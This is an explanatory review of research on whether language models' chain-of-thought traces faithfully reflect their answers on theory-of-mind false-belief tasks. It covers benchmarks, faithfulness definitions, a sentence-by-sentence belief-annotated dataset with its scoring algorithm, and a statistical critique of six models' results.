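# Faithfulness of chain-of-thought reasoning on theory-of-mind problems

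## Belief problems, reasoning traces and what "faithful" means

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what another agent believes, wants or knows. Premack and Woodruff coined the term in 1978, as Leslie (1994) recounts, for the way people predict and explain behaviour by appeal to mental states. Psychologists have studied it mostly in children, but more recently researchers have given the same tests to large language models. When asked what a character in a story believes, a model often writes out its reasoning before it answers, such as who was in the room, who left and what each person therefore thinks. This written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and research on "faithfulness" tries to determine whether it does.

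### The two standard tasks

A false-belief task is a story in which a character believes something untrue, followed by a question that can be answered correctly only by tracking that belief. If the character's belief matched the facts, a respondent could simply report the facts and appear to have understood the character. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) calls false-belief tasks "compact tests" of whether a reasoner separates the state of the world from an agent's belief about it.

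Wimmer and Perner introduced the method psychologists call "unexpected transfer" in 1983. Its best-known version is the Sally-Anne experiment of 1985. *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues, 2018) describes it as follows. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. Anne moves the marble to her own box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket, but very young children tend to say the box, where the marble is. According to Leslie's summary, children get it right by about age four.

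The other standard design, "unexpected contents", goes back to the Smarties task. The survey *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the procedure. A child guesses what is in a sweets box, sees that it holds pencils, watches the experimenter close it again, and then says what someone who has not looked inside will expect to find. Children generally pass at four or five. Barreau and Morton (1999) report that most three-year-olds, once they have seen the pencils, also cannot recall having believed that the tube held Smarties. Poor memory for the events does not seem to be the cause, since Perner, Leekam and Wimmer found in *Three-year-olds' difficulty with false belief* (1987) that younger three-year-olds kept failing even when they remembered the essential facts.

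Both designs convert easily into text. In one written version of the Smarties task, the character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) reports that GPT-4, a model from 2023, solved 75% of a set of such tasks, about the level of six-year-old children. But in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), Ullman changed details that should change the answer, such as making the popcorn bag transparent, and the slightly older GPT-3.5 often still attributed the false belief. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, contrast this with a later analysis by Pi and colleagues, who found that many such errors disappear when the prompt states that a person can see through a transparent bag. On that reading, the model lacked a fact about bags rather than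 a grasp of belief. Either way, a right answer to the original story is weak evidence about how the model reached it.

### One story, four questions

Nematzadeh and colleagues wrote a set of very short stories that show what the different questions test. Anne and Sally are in the kitchen, and the milk is in the fridge. Anne moves the milk to the pantry. In one version, Sally stays and watches. In another, she leaves before the move. In a third, she leaves before the move and comes back after Anne has left. In every version, the containers are transparent, so anyone who enters a room learns at once where things are.

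| Question | Sally stays | Sally leaves before the move | Sally leaves, then returns after Anne has gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: where was the milk at first? | fridge | fridge | fridge |
| Reality: where is the milk now? | pantry | pantry | pantry |
| First-order belief: where will Sally look? | pantry | fridge | pantry |
| Second-order belief: where does Anne think Sally will look? | pantry | fridge | fridge |

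The memory and reality questions are controls that check whether the respondent has followed the events. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) gives another reason to ask more than one question: a respondent with no theory of mind could pass by assuming the protagonist is always wrong.

The order of a belief is its depth of nesting. "Sally thinks the milk is in the pantry" is first order, and "Anne thinks that Sally thinks it is in the fridge" is second order. In the last column of the table, Sally has seen the milk in the pantry, so her belief is true, but Anne does not know that Sally came back, so her belief about Sally is false. Children master second-order beliefs later than first-order ones. In 1985, Perner and Wimmer tested children with a story about an ice-cream van, in which John does not know that Mary has heard about the van's new position, and found that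 six- and seven-year-olds could answer correctly. Nesting can go further, as in what Anne thinks Sally thinks Isabella thinks.

Nematzadeh and colleagues trained several small neural networks on these stories, and one of them often answered the second-order question correctly while failing the first-order one, the reverse of the human pattern. They noticed that the second-order answer is the same in both false-belief columns of the table, while the first-order answer differs. When they altered the data so that the first-order answers were also (incorrectly) the same, the network's median accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The network had apparently been learning which answer goes with which story structure, and its correct answers alone would not have revealed this.

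### The benchmarks

Six collections of belief questions supply most of the evidence on language models.

- **ToMi**, which Le, Boureau and Nickel built in 2019, consists of short Sally-Anne stories generated from templates, with questions up to second order.
- **Hi-ToM**, by He, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *HI-TOM*, goes up to fourth order, with five characters per story, some of whom make deceptive claims in public or in private.
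- **ExploreToM**, by Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, uses a program that keeps track of every character's beliefs and searches for stories that a given model gets wrong.
- **ToMBench**, from Chen and colleagues in 2024, covers eight tasks from the psychological literature in stories written by people, and asks about desires, emotions, intentions and knowledge as well as beliefs.
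- **FANToM**, from Kim and colleagues in 2023, replaces the story with a conversation that characters join and leave, so that some of them miss what the others said.
- **ToMATO**, by Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2025), in *ToMATO*, draws its questions from conversations between two role-playing models, whose hidden "thoughts" supply the correct answers.

### Where the trace comes from

A model's chain of thought, or trace, is the text it writes while working toward an answer. The older way to get one is chain-of-thought prompting, which means instructing the model to write out its reasoning. For example, He and colleagues ran every Hi-ToM question twice, once telling the model to pick an option without explanation and once telling it to answer and explain its thinking step by step. The newer way is to use a reasoning model, which developers have trained further, usually by reinforcement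 learning (rewarding outputs that succeed), to write a long trace by default before it responds.

Prompted traces tend to be short and orderly, while a reasoning model's trace can go back and forth. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) prints excerpts in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, considering whether a character called Jake is delighted with a box, alternates between Jake's love of shoes and the fact that "he knows there are toys inside". That clause is a stated belief, which in the following sections means a belief that the trace attributes to a character at some point in the story. For Claude, Anthropic's model, the same paper prints a summary of the reasoning, which is one step further from whatever the model computed.

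Comparing a model's accuracy with and without a reasoning trace does not show whether its answers depend on the trace. On Hi-ToM, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4's accuracy from 58.1% to 59.9% and GPT-3.5's from 27.5% to 35.5%, and lowered that of the open model Guanaco from 33.3% to 31.0%. He and colleagues suggest that a deceptive claim in the story can cause an error in one step, which later steps then amplify. This explanation holds only if the answer depends on the steps. But a model that took its answer straight from the story in both conditions, and wrote the steps without using them, would also show little change.

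### Four properties of a trace

In the version of the milk story where Sally leaves before the move, the question is where she will look. A model might write the trace "Sally saw the milk in the fridge. She was out of the room when Anne moved it, so she still thinks it is in the fridge" and then answer "fridge". This output could be good in four different ways.

*Trace correctness* is whether the beliefs stated in the trace match the gold belief annotation, in which people or a program have recorded each character's correct belief after each step of the story. *Trace–answer agreement* is whether the final answer, right or wrong, follows from the stated beliefs. *Faithfulness* is whether the trace reflects the process that produced the answer. *Plausibility* is whether a reader finds the trace convincing. The first two can be checked from the text and the annotation. Plausibility depends on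 both the reader and the text, and faithfulness depends on the process that produced the answer, which the text alone does not reveal.

Small changes to the example show that a trace can be correct, agree with the answer or be faithful without being all three. If the trace stays the same but the model answers "pantry", the trace is correct but the answer doesn't follow from it. If the trace says that Sally watched the move and concluded that the milk is in the pantry, and the model answers "pantry", the trace is wrong but agrees with the answer. It may also be faithful, since the model may have misread who was in the room and reasoned from that mistake. If the same wrong trace comes before the answer "fridge", the model got the right answer from something other than the beliefs stated in the trace. A benchmark that scores only answers would mark this last output correct.

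In the hardest case, the trace is correct and the answer agrees with it, but the model would have answered "fridge" whatever the trace contained, because it had matched the story to the many Sally-Anne stories in its training data. Its output is word for word the same as that of a model that used the trace to work out the answer. Telling the two apart requires an intervention, such as rewriting the trace so that Sally stays and watches, then checking whether the answer changes to "pantry".

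Plausibility is a poor guide to any of the other three. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* includes a summary of Claude's reasoning on a problem that models failed. The summary describes the problem as "a classic false belief task" and explains that a character will be wrong about where a flower is because he does not know that it moved. This explanation is plausible and would solve the textbook problem, but the actual problem differed in a way that, the paper argues, one has to visualise to notice. Conversely, R1's back-and-forth about Jake is tedious to read, but its untidiness is not evidence that something else drove the answer.

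### Two paths from story to answer

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) describes two paths by which information from the story can reach the answer. If P is the prompt, C the chain of thought and A the answer, the information can pass through the trace, P → C → A, or go directly, P → A. Both paths are open because a language model generates each new word-piece from all the text before it. When it generates the answer, it has access to both the story and the trace, and it need not use the trace.

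For a trace to be faithful in their sense, it has to meet three conditions.

The trace must be *sufficient*, meaning that anyone who knows it should have little doubt about the answer. The entropy H(A | C), the uncertainty about the answer A that remains once the trace C is known, should therefore be low. With two equally likely containers, the uncertainty is one bit before the trace is known. A trace ending in "so Sally thinks it is in the fridge" brings it close to zero, provided the model answers as its traces suggest.

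The trace must also be *complete*. Once C is known, the prompt should add almost nothing about the answer, so the conditional mutual information I(P; A | C) should be near zero. If a detail in the prompt changes the answer but does not appear in the trace, it affected the answer through the direct path.

Finally, the trace must be *necessary*, meaning that A depends causally on C and that disturbing the trace changes the answer. Jia and colleagues stress that reading transcripts cannot establish this. One has to disturb the trace and check whether the answer changes.

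None of the conditions guarantees the others. A trace can contain enough information to determine the answer without causing it, as with the memorised Sally-Anne story. A model's answer may depend on the trace for who left the room and also on information in the prompt that the trace omits, which makes the trace necessary but incomplete. Completeness holds trivially if a model outputs "fridge" for every story, because its answers have no variation for the prompt to explain.

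Researchers disagree about what faithfulness is for. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, treat it as a match between what the trace presents as decisive and how the model behaves. If the trace gives Sally's absence as the reason, the model should answer "pantry" when the story is changed so that she stays. A model could pass this test without using its trace, by working out Sally's belief directly from who was present and then writing a trace that accurately describes that reasoning. Such a trace is faithful by the standard of Pres and colleagues but not by that of Jia and colleagues, because the answer would have been the same without it. An accurate description may be enough for a reader who wants to know why the model said "fridge". It is less reassuring for a reader who hopes to catch errors by watching the trace, since a computation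 that does not need the trace can stop matching it without any effect on the answers. The milk story is short enough for a capable model to solve directly, so the two standards can easily lead to different verdicts on it. Tests that cut, edit or probe the trace mainly assess whether it meets the stricter standard of Jia and colleagues.

### Why belief stories suit the question

The correct intermediate steps in a belief story can be spelled out, which is hard to do for many other kinds of reasoning. A proof can take several routes, for example, and advice rests on considerations that nobody can list in full. After each sentence of the milk story, there are four things to know: where the milk is, where Sally thinks it is, where Anne thinks it is, and where Anne thinks Sally thinks it is. Each has one of two values once the story has mentioned the milk. Sclar and colleagues make this explicit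 in ExploreToM, where every action is a function that takes the current state of the world and everyone's beliefs and returns the next state. Their program computes the right answers from those states without a language model, and each answer is yes or no, an object, a container or a room.

This lets researchers measure a trace's correctness line by line. It also lets them make more precise predictions about interventions. Someone who replaces "fridge" with "pantry" in a stated belief knows which answer should follow if the model is using the trace, whereas an edit to a paragraph of advice gives no such prediction. Sclar and colleagues call a question "interesting" if the answer would differ for another character. This criterion excludes questions that a model could answer without attending to whose belief is at issue.

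The same smallness is also a drawback, because it makes the direct path easy. With only two containers, as in ToMi, a guess is right half the time, so a trace and an answer with no connection between them will often agree by accident. This is less likely in Hi-ToM. It has fifteen answer choices, as *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) notes, which puts chance at about 6.7%, and its correct answers are spread fairly evenly through the story. But Hi-ToM has many more beliefs to track. With five characters, and no character appearing twice in a chain, there are 205 chains of belief from first to fourth order, each with its own correct value at every step. A program can easily track these, but no trace will include them all, and a missing belief is harder to score than a wrong one.

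Some answers are correct only under a benchmark's own assumptions. Sally's belief in the last column of the table is true only because the containers are stipulated to be transparent. In Hi-ToM, a listener believes a speaker only if the speaker left the room later than the listener, and each story comes with a list of such assumptions. ToMATO differs most from the milk story because its correct answers are thoughts that a model wrote while playing a character. The benchmark treats those thoughts as the character's real state of mind. Human participants matched them on 87.5% of first-order belief questions, which suggests that the conversation does not always determine what the character thought. Stories with few characters, explicit rules and a correct belief recorded after every sentence are therefore the clearest material for checking traces.

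## A dataset that records the correct belief after every sentence

In *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of short false-belief stories by hand. They altered the stories in ten ways and recorded what the main character should believe after each sentence. A model has to write its own version of that record before it answers, so a program can compare the two entry by entry.

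### Seven scenes, 68 tasks, 1,088 questions

The dataset starts from seven scenes, each with a character, one or two containers, and the objects that might be inside. Every scene has one unaltered false-belief task and up to ten altered versions of it. Some alterations make no sense in some scenes, so there are 68 tasks rather than 77. A template turns each task into 16 questions, for a total of 1,088.

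Four scenes follow one of the two classic designs and three follow the other. The four are probably based on the Smarties test, in which a container is mislabelled, and the three on the Sally-Anne test, in which something changes while the character is away. One of the alterations makes the label useless to the character, so it requires a scene with a label, and the published accuracies imply that this alteration exists for exactly four scenes. Nickel and colleagues swap the standard names for the two designs, which *CogToM* (2026), another recent benchmark, uses correctly. They connect "unexpected content" with the Sally-Anne test and "unexpected transfer" with the Smarties test.

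The template comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) and yields 16 questions from the popcorn story. In the false-belief scenario, Sam reads the "chocolate" label without looking inside the bag. Three control scenarios each remove the cause of her mistake: she looks into the bag first, the label is accurate, or a cousin phones to tell her what the bag holds and she believes it. Swapping popcorn and chocolate throughout gives four more scenarios, which guards against a model that favours one of the words. For each of the eight scenarios, the model completes two sentences, one about what Sam sees when she opens the bag and one about what she tells a friend she has found.

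Only two of the 16 questions in each task, the original and its swapped twin, ask what the uninformed character believes, for a total of 136 across the 68 tasks. The rest test whether the model has followed the story and whether it changes its answer when the character has better information. Kosinski counted a task as solved only if a model got all 16 right. Nickel and colleagues score each question separately, so a model can score well on the 1,088 questions overall while getting many of the 136 wrong.

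### The ten alterations

The first five alterations come from Ullman's *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, which tried them on one story of each classic type. In one of Ullman's versions, Sam fills the bag with popcorn and writes the "chocolate" label herself, but GPT-3.5 still gave an 87% probability that she believes it contains chocolate. In another, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box, and the model gave a 99% probability that he thinks the cat is in the basket. Nickel and colleagues applied these alterations across their scenes and added five of their own.

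| Alteration | What is different | Scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent container | The character can see what is inside | 7 |
| Preposition replacement | The mangos are on the box, not in it | 5 |
| Uninformative label | The character cannot read | 4 |
| Late label | The character filled or labelled the container in person | 7 |
| Non-protagonist belief | The question is about another character | 7 |
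| Automatic change | Green mangos ripen and turn red, which Charlie does not know | 5 |
| Unrelated information | The story mentions other objects that play no part | 7 |
| Induction from baseline | The bag has always held sweets before | 6 |
| Untrustworthy testimony | A sister who usually lies says what is inside | 6 |
| Conclusion from sentiment | The character infers the contents from what the givers know she likes | 7 |

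The scene counts are inferred from the published accuracies. Each scene has two questions about the uninformed character's belief, so accuracies in steps of 1/14 indicate seven scenes, and accuracies in steps of 1/8 indicate four. The counts total 61, or 68 with the seven unaltered tasks.

The alterations have different effects on the correct belief. Unrelated objects leave it unchanged, while a transparent bag reverses it. If the character cannot read, the label gives her no reason to believe anything about the contents. Answering the mango story requires knowing a fact about fruit and knowing that Charlie is unaware of it.

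Ullman noted that a model might fail a problem where the cat is on the box because it misunderstands the scene or the word "on", rather than anyone's belief. A record of the correct belief after each sentence can at least show where the model first went wrong.

### Esther and the paper bag

The unaltered task that Nickel and colleagues print has five sentences. The right-hand column gives the gold belief about the contents after each one.

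| Sentence, in paraphrase | Esther's belief |
|---|---|
| 1. Esther finds an opaque paper bag that is new to her. | unknown |
| 2. The bag contains sweets and no vegetables. | unknown |
| 3. Its label says "vegetables", not "sweets". | unknown |
| 4. Esther leaves the bag closed. | unknown |
| 5. She reads the label. | vegetables |

Sentences 2 and 3 tell the reader things that Esther doesn't know. A model that treats the reader's knowledge as hers will write "sweets" after sentence 2. One that has learned to connect labels with beliefs may write "vegetables" after sentence 3, before she has read the label. Both can still finish with the correct answer, "vegetables", so the mistake is visible only in the intermediate entries.

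Nickel and colleagues' format allows the answer "unknown", which Kosinski's earlier sentence-by-sentence test of GPT-4 left little room for. Kosinski restarted the model each time with a slightly longer piece of the popcorn story and had it complete a sentence in which Sam tells her friend what she has found. Given no story at all, the model said a bag full of money in 79.5% of completions. After the first sentence, which says that the bag is filled with popcorn, it said popcorn in 98.8%, even though Sam had not yet appeared in the story.

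### Esther and the gift box

The altered version of the story, an example of "conclusion from sentiment", is longer and harder to annotate.

| Sentence, in paraphrase | Esther's belief |
|---|---|
| 1. Esther finds an opaque gift box with a card in her room. | unknown |
| 2. She does not know what it contains. | unknown |
| 3. She shakes it and can tell that it holds small pieces, such as chocolate truffles or licorice. | unknown |
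| 4. She reads the card. | unknown |
| 5. It says the present is from her parents, who are sure she will like it. | unknown |
| 6. She had told them that she loves chocolate truffles and no other sweets, licorice included. | chocolate truffles |
| 7. The box contains licorice and no truffles. | chocolate truffles |
| 8. Esther leaves the box closed. | chocolate truffles |

In this story, which has no misleading label, Esther's false belief comes from a sensible inference. Her parents know what she likes and are sure she will like this, so she concludes that the box must contain truffles. To reproduce her belief, a model has to combine sentences 3, 5 and 6, then keep the belief unchanged when the reader learns the truth in sentence 7.

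Esther talked with her parents before she found the box, so she could have drawn her conclusion as soon as she read the card in sentence 5. The gold belief doesn't change until sentence 6, because that is when the reader learns about the conversation. The annotations therefore record what a reader can infer about Esther's belief so far, which is not always what she believes at that point in the story. In the paper-bag story, the two are the same.

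Sentence 3 has a different problem. The printed gold belief is "unknown", but after shaking the box, Esther has narrowed the contents down to something like truffles or licorice. "Truffles or licorice" would also be a reasonable entry, and arguably a more accurate one.

### Why each gold belief is a set

Nickel and colleagues record a set of acceptable beliefs after each sentence, instead of a single one, so that the set can contain both beliefs where the text allows two readings. In both Esther stories, every set has just one member.

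If each sentence only has a set of acceptable beliefs, a trace can pass even when its beliefs don't make sense as a sequence. Suppose Esther peeks into a dim bag of sweets and then puts it on a shelf. After she peeks, "unknown" and "sweets" are both acceptable, because the text doesn't say whether she could make anything out. Both are still acceptable after she puts the bag away, which gives her no new information. But a change from "sweets" to "unknown" would mean she forgot what she saw for no reason, and a change from "unknown" to "sweets" would mean she learned the contents by putting the bag away.

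The beliefs acceptable at a later step therefore depend on the ones the trace has already stated. In effect, the annotation describes a set of valid chains, and a correct trace must follow one of them from start to finish.

### What the model has to return

Nickel and colleagues gave six open models each question under two kinds of prompt. One asked for the answer directly. The other asked for the character's belief after every sentence and then the final answer, all in JSON, a text format that programs can read, and included one example of the format. In the paper bag example, a perfect response would list "unknown" four times, then "vegetables", and then answer the question.

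Nickel and colleagues discarded responses with faulty JSON. Vicuna, the smallest of the six models, seems to have lost three of its 14 responses to the unaltered questions about the uninformed character's belief, since its scores on them are multiples of 1/11. They acknowledge that smaller models often fail to produce the required structure, which limits how well their most precise measure can assess those models.

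The format also influences the reasoning it is meant to record. An instruction to write down Esther's belief after every sentence signals to the model that the problem is about her belief and that this belief may change. A model that tracks beliefs well with this instruction might not do so without it.

### The strict test of a trace

Nickel and colleagues mainly measure trace correctness with a pass-or-fail test they call "proper subsequence". To pass, a trace must state the beliefs of a gold chain in the same order and end on the same belief. It may leave out repetitions, so a trace that says "unknown" once instead of four times can still pass.

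The algorithm works through the trace and the gold chain together, starting with the first entry of each.

1. If the two current entries match, it moves forward one place in both.
2. If they differ, but the gold entry repeats the one before it and is not the last in the chain, it moves forward in the gold chain only.
3. If they differ in any other case, the trace fails.

Once either list runs out, the trace passes if each of its entries has a match and its last entry is the same as the last gold entry.

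For example, the paper-bag chain is "unknown" four times and then "vegetables", and a trace reads "unknown, vegetables". The first entries match. The algorithm then compares the trace's "vegetables" with the second gold "unknown". They differ, but the algorithm skips the second, third and fourth "unknown" because they repeat the first. The trace's "vegetables" then matches the gold "vegetables", so the trace passes.

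The trace "sweets, vegetables" fails at the first comparison because "sweets" does not match "unknown" and the first gold entry has no earlier entry to repeat. Nickel and colleagues use this trace in their opening illustration, where it leads to the correct answer, "vegetables".

A trace can omit repetitions and still pass the test, but it can't add them. A trace with "unknown" five times before "vegetables" fails because its fifth "unknown" is compared with the gold "vegetables". A model that split one sentence of the story into two steps would fail this way even if it made no mistake about Esther.

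Short traces also hide mistakes about timing. If a model writes all five entries and gives Esther's belief as "vegetables" from sentence 3 onwards, the trace fails because it has three "vegetables" entries and the gold chain has one. The same model would pass if it reported only the change, as "unknown, vegetables". This should be uncommon, because the model is told to write an entry after every sentence.

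The test does not use the final answer, so a model could write a perfect chain, answer "sweets", and still have its trace counted as correct. Nickel and colleagues correlate the correctness of the trace with the correctness of the answer, but this does not check whether the answer follows from the last stated belief.

### Three measures of partial overlap

Nickel and colleagues also compute three partial-credit scores, which they describe as approximations that are easier to implement than the strict test.

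The first uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), meaning the longest list of entries that appears in both chains in the same order, with gaps allowed. It divides the length of that list by the length of the trace:

LCS precision = LCS(gold, trace) / length of trace

The second has the same form, but the shared list may skip only repetitions, as in the strict test. Unlike in that test, the list need not reach the final belief. Nickel and colleagues call this list the longest common "pre-proper" subsequence (LCPS). In practice, this measure gives credit for the part of the trace before the first real departure from the gold chain.

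The third, transition overlap, is the share of distinct belief changes in the trace that also occur in the gold chain, regardless of order. One such change is from "unknown" to "vegetables".

The table gives all four measures for some possible traces of the paper-bag story, to show how far the measures can differ. The last column counts only steps at which the belief changes.

| Trace | Strict test | LCS precision | LCPS precision | Transition overlap |
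|---|---|---|---|---|
| unknown, vegetables | pass | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| sweets, vegetables | fail | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| vegetables | fail | 1 | 0 | undefined |
| unknown ×3, sweets, vegetables | fail | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| unknown ×2, vegetables ×3 | fail | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |

A trace containing only the word "vegetables" gets perfect LCS precision, because the score is divided by the length of the trace and omissions aren't penalized. The trace in the last row, where Esther adopts her belief two sentences too early, gets a perfect score for transition overlap, because the change is correct and the measure doesn't depend on when it happens. In the fourth row, the trace is right for three sentences, switches to the reader's point of view, and then becomes correct again. This error barely lowers its LCS precision.

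### Two gaps in the printed algorithm

The printed code decides whether a gold entry is a repetition by comparing the entry at position j with the one at position j − 1. Positions start at 0, so for the first entry the code looks up position −1, which in Python, the project's language, means the last entry in the list. The code therefore compares the first gold belief with the final one.

This does no harm in the paper-bag story. When "sweets" fails to match the first "unknown", the code compares that "unknown" with the final "vegetables", finds that they differ, and correctly fails the trace. But the code can wrongly pass a trace when the gold chain begins and ends with the same belief. Suppose Esther doesn't know what is in a bag, then hears from her sister that it holds sweets, then remembers that her sister usually lies. The gold chain could be "unknown, sweets, unknown". Given the trace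 "sweets, unknown", the code treats the first "unknown" in the gold chain as a repetition, skips it, matches the other two entries and passes the trace, even though the first belief is missing. Requiring j to be greater than 0 before making the comparison would fix this.

The same chain shows a second gap. The code checks that the last entry of the trace equals the last gold entry, but not that the comparison has reached the end of the gold chain. A trace consisting of the single word "unknown" therefore passes, even though it omits the belief in sweets, because it matches the first gold entry and the chain also ends in "unknown".

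Both gaps matter only when a character's belief changes and later returns to an earlier value. Neither Esther story contains such a return. If the experiments ran the code as printed, the effect on the scores depends on how many of the other chains contain one.

### What hand annotation costs and leaves out

With five to eight sentences per story, the 68 tasks require very roughly 340 to 540 judgements about what a character should believe, not counting work on alternative readings or the template versions. Nickel and colleagues wrote all the material themselves, without crowdworkers. They consider this method probably too expensive for large datasets and suggest that future researchers might use language models to generate the stories. A program like ExploreToM's can produce gold beliefs with little effort, but only for events whose effects on belief someone has already turned into rules,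 and it would be hard to write such a rule for Esther's inference from her parents' confidence.

Nickel and colleagues also list collecting human results on the altered tasks as future work. These results matter most for stories like the gift box, where the gold belief rests on a judgement about what a reasonable person would conclude. If a good share of readers thought Esther would still be unsure after reading the card, a trace in which she is unsure should be marked correct.

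The dataset covers only false-belief tasks, not reasoning about desires or recognising a faux pas, where a speaker says something hurtful or awkward without realising it. The annotation also records beliefs without the reasons for them. A model could write "vegetables" after sentence 5 because Esther has read the label, or because "vegetables" was the last food the story mentioned, and the trace would be the same either way.

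Free-form traces are also outside its scope. A model reasoning in its own words might write that Esther has not looked yet and that the label will fool her. Someone would have to decide which belief this attributes to her, and after which sentence. Nickel and colleagues excluded reasoning models because researchers generally cannot control the structure of their traces.

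## What six models did, and what a correlation can show

Nickel and colleagues tested six open models from 2023 and 2024: Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 (70 billion parameters each), Vicuna (33 billion), Yi (34 billion), Mixtral, and DBRX (132 billion). They excluded reasoning models, so the results cover older models that wrote a trace only when prompted. Writing down the character's beliefs before answering raised accuracy slightly overall, with large gains on some alterations and losses on others. Correct traces also tended to come with correct answers. The study bases its main claim about faithfulness on this correlation, which could also occur if a model's answers did not depend on its traces.

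### Accuracy with and without a trace

The table covers the 136 questions about what the uninformed character believes. It gives the six models' average accuracy, the change in percentage points, and the smallest and largest changes for a single model.

| Story type | Without trace (%) | With trace (%) | Change | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 67.2 | 89.6 | +22.4 | −14.3 to +57.1 |
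| Untrustworthy testimony | 36.1 | 61.1 | +25.0 | +8.3 to +50.0 |
| Unrelated information | 66.7 | 78.6 | +11.9 | −14.3 to +35.7 |
| Non-protagonist belief | 71.5 | 77.1 | +5.6 | −7.1 to +15.4 |
| Transparent container | 38.9 | 43.5 | +4.6 | −15.4 to +28.6 |
| Late label | 45.9 | 50.4 | +4.5 | −15.4 to +41.7 |
| Induction from baseline | 50.8 | 51.9 | +1.1 | −18.2 to +25.0 |
| Uninformative label | 35.4 | 27.1 | −8.3 | −25.0 to +12.5 |
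| Preposition replacement | 32.9 | 24.2 | −8.8 | −30.0 to +20.0 |
| Automatic change | 55.7 | 43.6 | −12.1 | −30.0 to 0.0 |
| Conclusion from sentiment | 37.6 | 25.5 | −12.1 | −28.6 to +7.1 |
| All 136 questions | 49.9 | 53.8 | +3.9 | 0.0 to +7.4 |

Most of the gain on unaltered stories comes from Vicuna, which went from 27.3% to 81.8%, and Yi, which went from 42.9% to 100%. Llama 3 was already at 100%, and Mixtral got two more questions wrong with a trace than without one. The unaltered stories also account for much of the overall gain. Without them, the average improvement would be about two percentage points, based on the published accuracies.

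Untrustworthy testimony is the only alteration on which all six models improved. No model improved on automatic change, the type with the ripening mangos, and some did even worse on conclusion from sentiment. With a trace, Mixtral answered none of the 14 questions correctly and DBRX answered one. Scores that low suggest a consistent wrong answer rather than guessing. In the gift-box story, that answer is most likely "licorice", which the reader learns about in the seventh sentence without Esther ever finding out.

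Nickel and colleagues suggest that details early in a story, such as the fact that the character cannot read, influence the model less after it has written several lines of its own. This would explain some of the losses, but they did not test it, which they could have done by moving the crucial detail to the end of the story. The explanation also fits the gift box story poorly, because the sentence about Esther's taste in sweets is the sixth of eight.

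Traces also lowered accuracy on many of the control questions, including those that ask what is really in the container. Yi's accuracy over all 16 question types fell from 78.0% to 75.9% even though its accuracy on the false-belief questions rose, so the losses must have come from the controls. Vicuna and DBRX show the same pattern.

### How little fourteen questions can show

Each model answered at most 14 false-belief questions per story type, and at most eight for uninformative labels. One answer therefore changes a model's score by at least seven points, and sometimes by more than twelve, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide. DBRX lost 21.4 points on conclusions from sentiment, with an interval from −49.0 to +6.2. Even over all the false-belief questions together, the interval for the effect of a trace includes zero for every model, including Llama 3, which gained the most (−3.0 to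 +19.3).

There are 66 combinations of model and story type, counting the unaltered stories as one type. In six of them the interval excludes zero, and all six are gains: Vicuna and Yi on unaltered stories, Vicuna on late labels and untrustworthy testimony, and Mixtral on transparent containers and unrelated information. Chance alone would produce about three such results. No single loss is distinguishable from zero. The average losses of 12.1 points are somewhat stronger evidence because several models' scores fell, but the models all answered the same questions, so their results are not independent.

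The 14 questions are not independent of one another either, because they consist of seven stories and their swapped twins. If a model tends to get both twins right or both wrong, the intervals are too narrow.

Nickel and colleagues also sort the models by whether they exceed 50% accuracy. A model has "ostensible" theory of mind if it exceeds 50% on the unaltered stories, "robust" theory of mind if it does so on all ten alterations, and "limited robust" theory of mind if it does so on at least five. None of the models is robust. Nickel and colleagues classify Llama 3 and DBRX as having limited robustness, both with and without traces. The published accuracies with traces match this classification. Without traces, however, Llama 2 exceeds 50% on five alterations and Llama 3 on four, with two more at exactly 50%, so a single answer can change a model's classification.

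These accuracies also no longer reflect what language models can do. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* used newly written problems based on Ullman's alterations, because newer models might have seen the published ones in training, and found reasoning models consistently more robust than other models. It attributes the gain to finding the right solution more reliably, not to a new kind of reasoning about minds. The older models are still useful for studying faithfulness because they made enough mistakes in both their traces and their answers to allow a comparison.

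### Gains from wrong traces

Writing a trace might raise accuracy even if the trace's content doesn't matter, for example because the instruction to list beliefs makes the model more careful. Nickel and colleagues call this a placebo effect. To look for it, they sorted the questions by whether the model's trace passed their strict test, then measured how much writing a trace changed accuracy in each group.

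An earlier, anonymous version of the study, *Understanding Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, reports gains where the trace was correct, from 4.9 points for Llama 2 to 15.7 for Llama 3. Five of the six models gained substantially only where the trace was correct. Mixtral was the exception, gaining 18.9 points where its trace was wrong and 7.0 where it was correct. Nickel and colleagues conclude from the other five that correct reasoning is important for reaching the correct answer.

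That conclusion is unsafe because the questions were sorted after the fact, by whether the trace was correct. Suppose a model reads a certain kind of story correctly half the time with either prompt, and that its trace and its answer both come from that reading. When its trace is correct, so is its answer, but without a trace it would have answered only half of the same questions correctly. The questions with correct traces would show a gain of 50 points and those with incorrect traces a loss of 50, although asking for a trace changed nothing overall. Llama 2 may be a mild case of this. It answered 62 of 133 false-belief questions correctly under both prompts, and did slightly worse with a trace when the controls are included, yet it still shows a gain where its trace was correct.

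The comparison between Mixtral's two groups is also hard to interpret, because the groups must have covered different or incomplete sets of questions. Mixtral's overall gain was 3.0 points on the false-belief questions and 6.8 on all questions. If the two groups together made up either set, the overall gain for that set would lie between the groups' gains of 7.0 and 18.9, but both overall gains are below 7.0.

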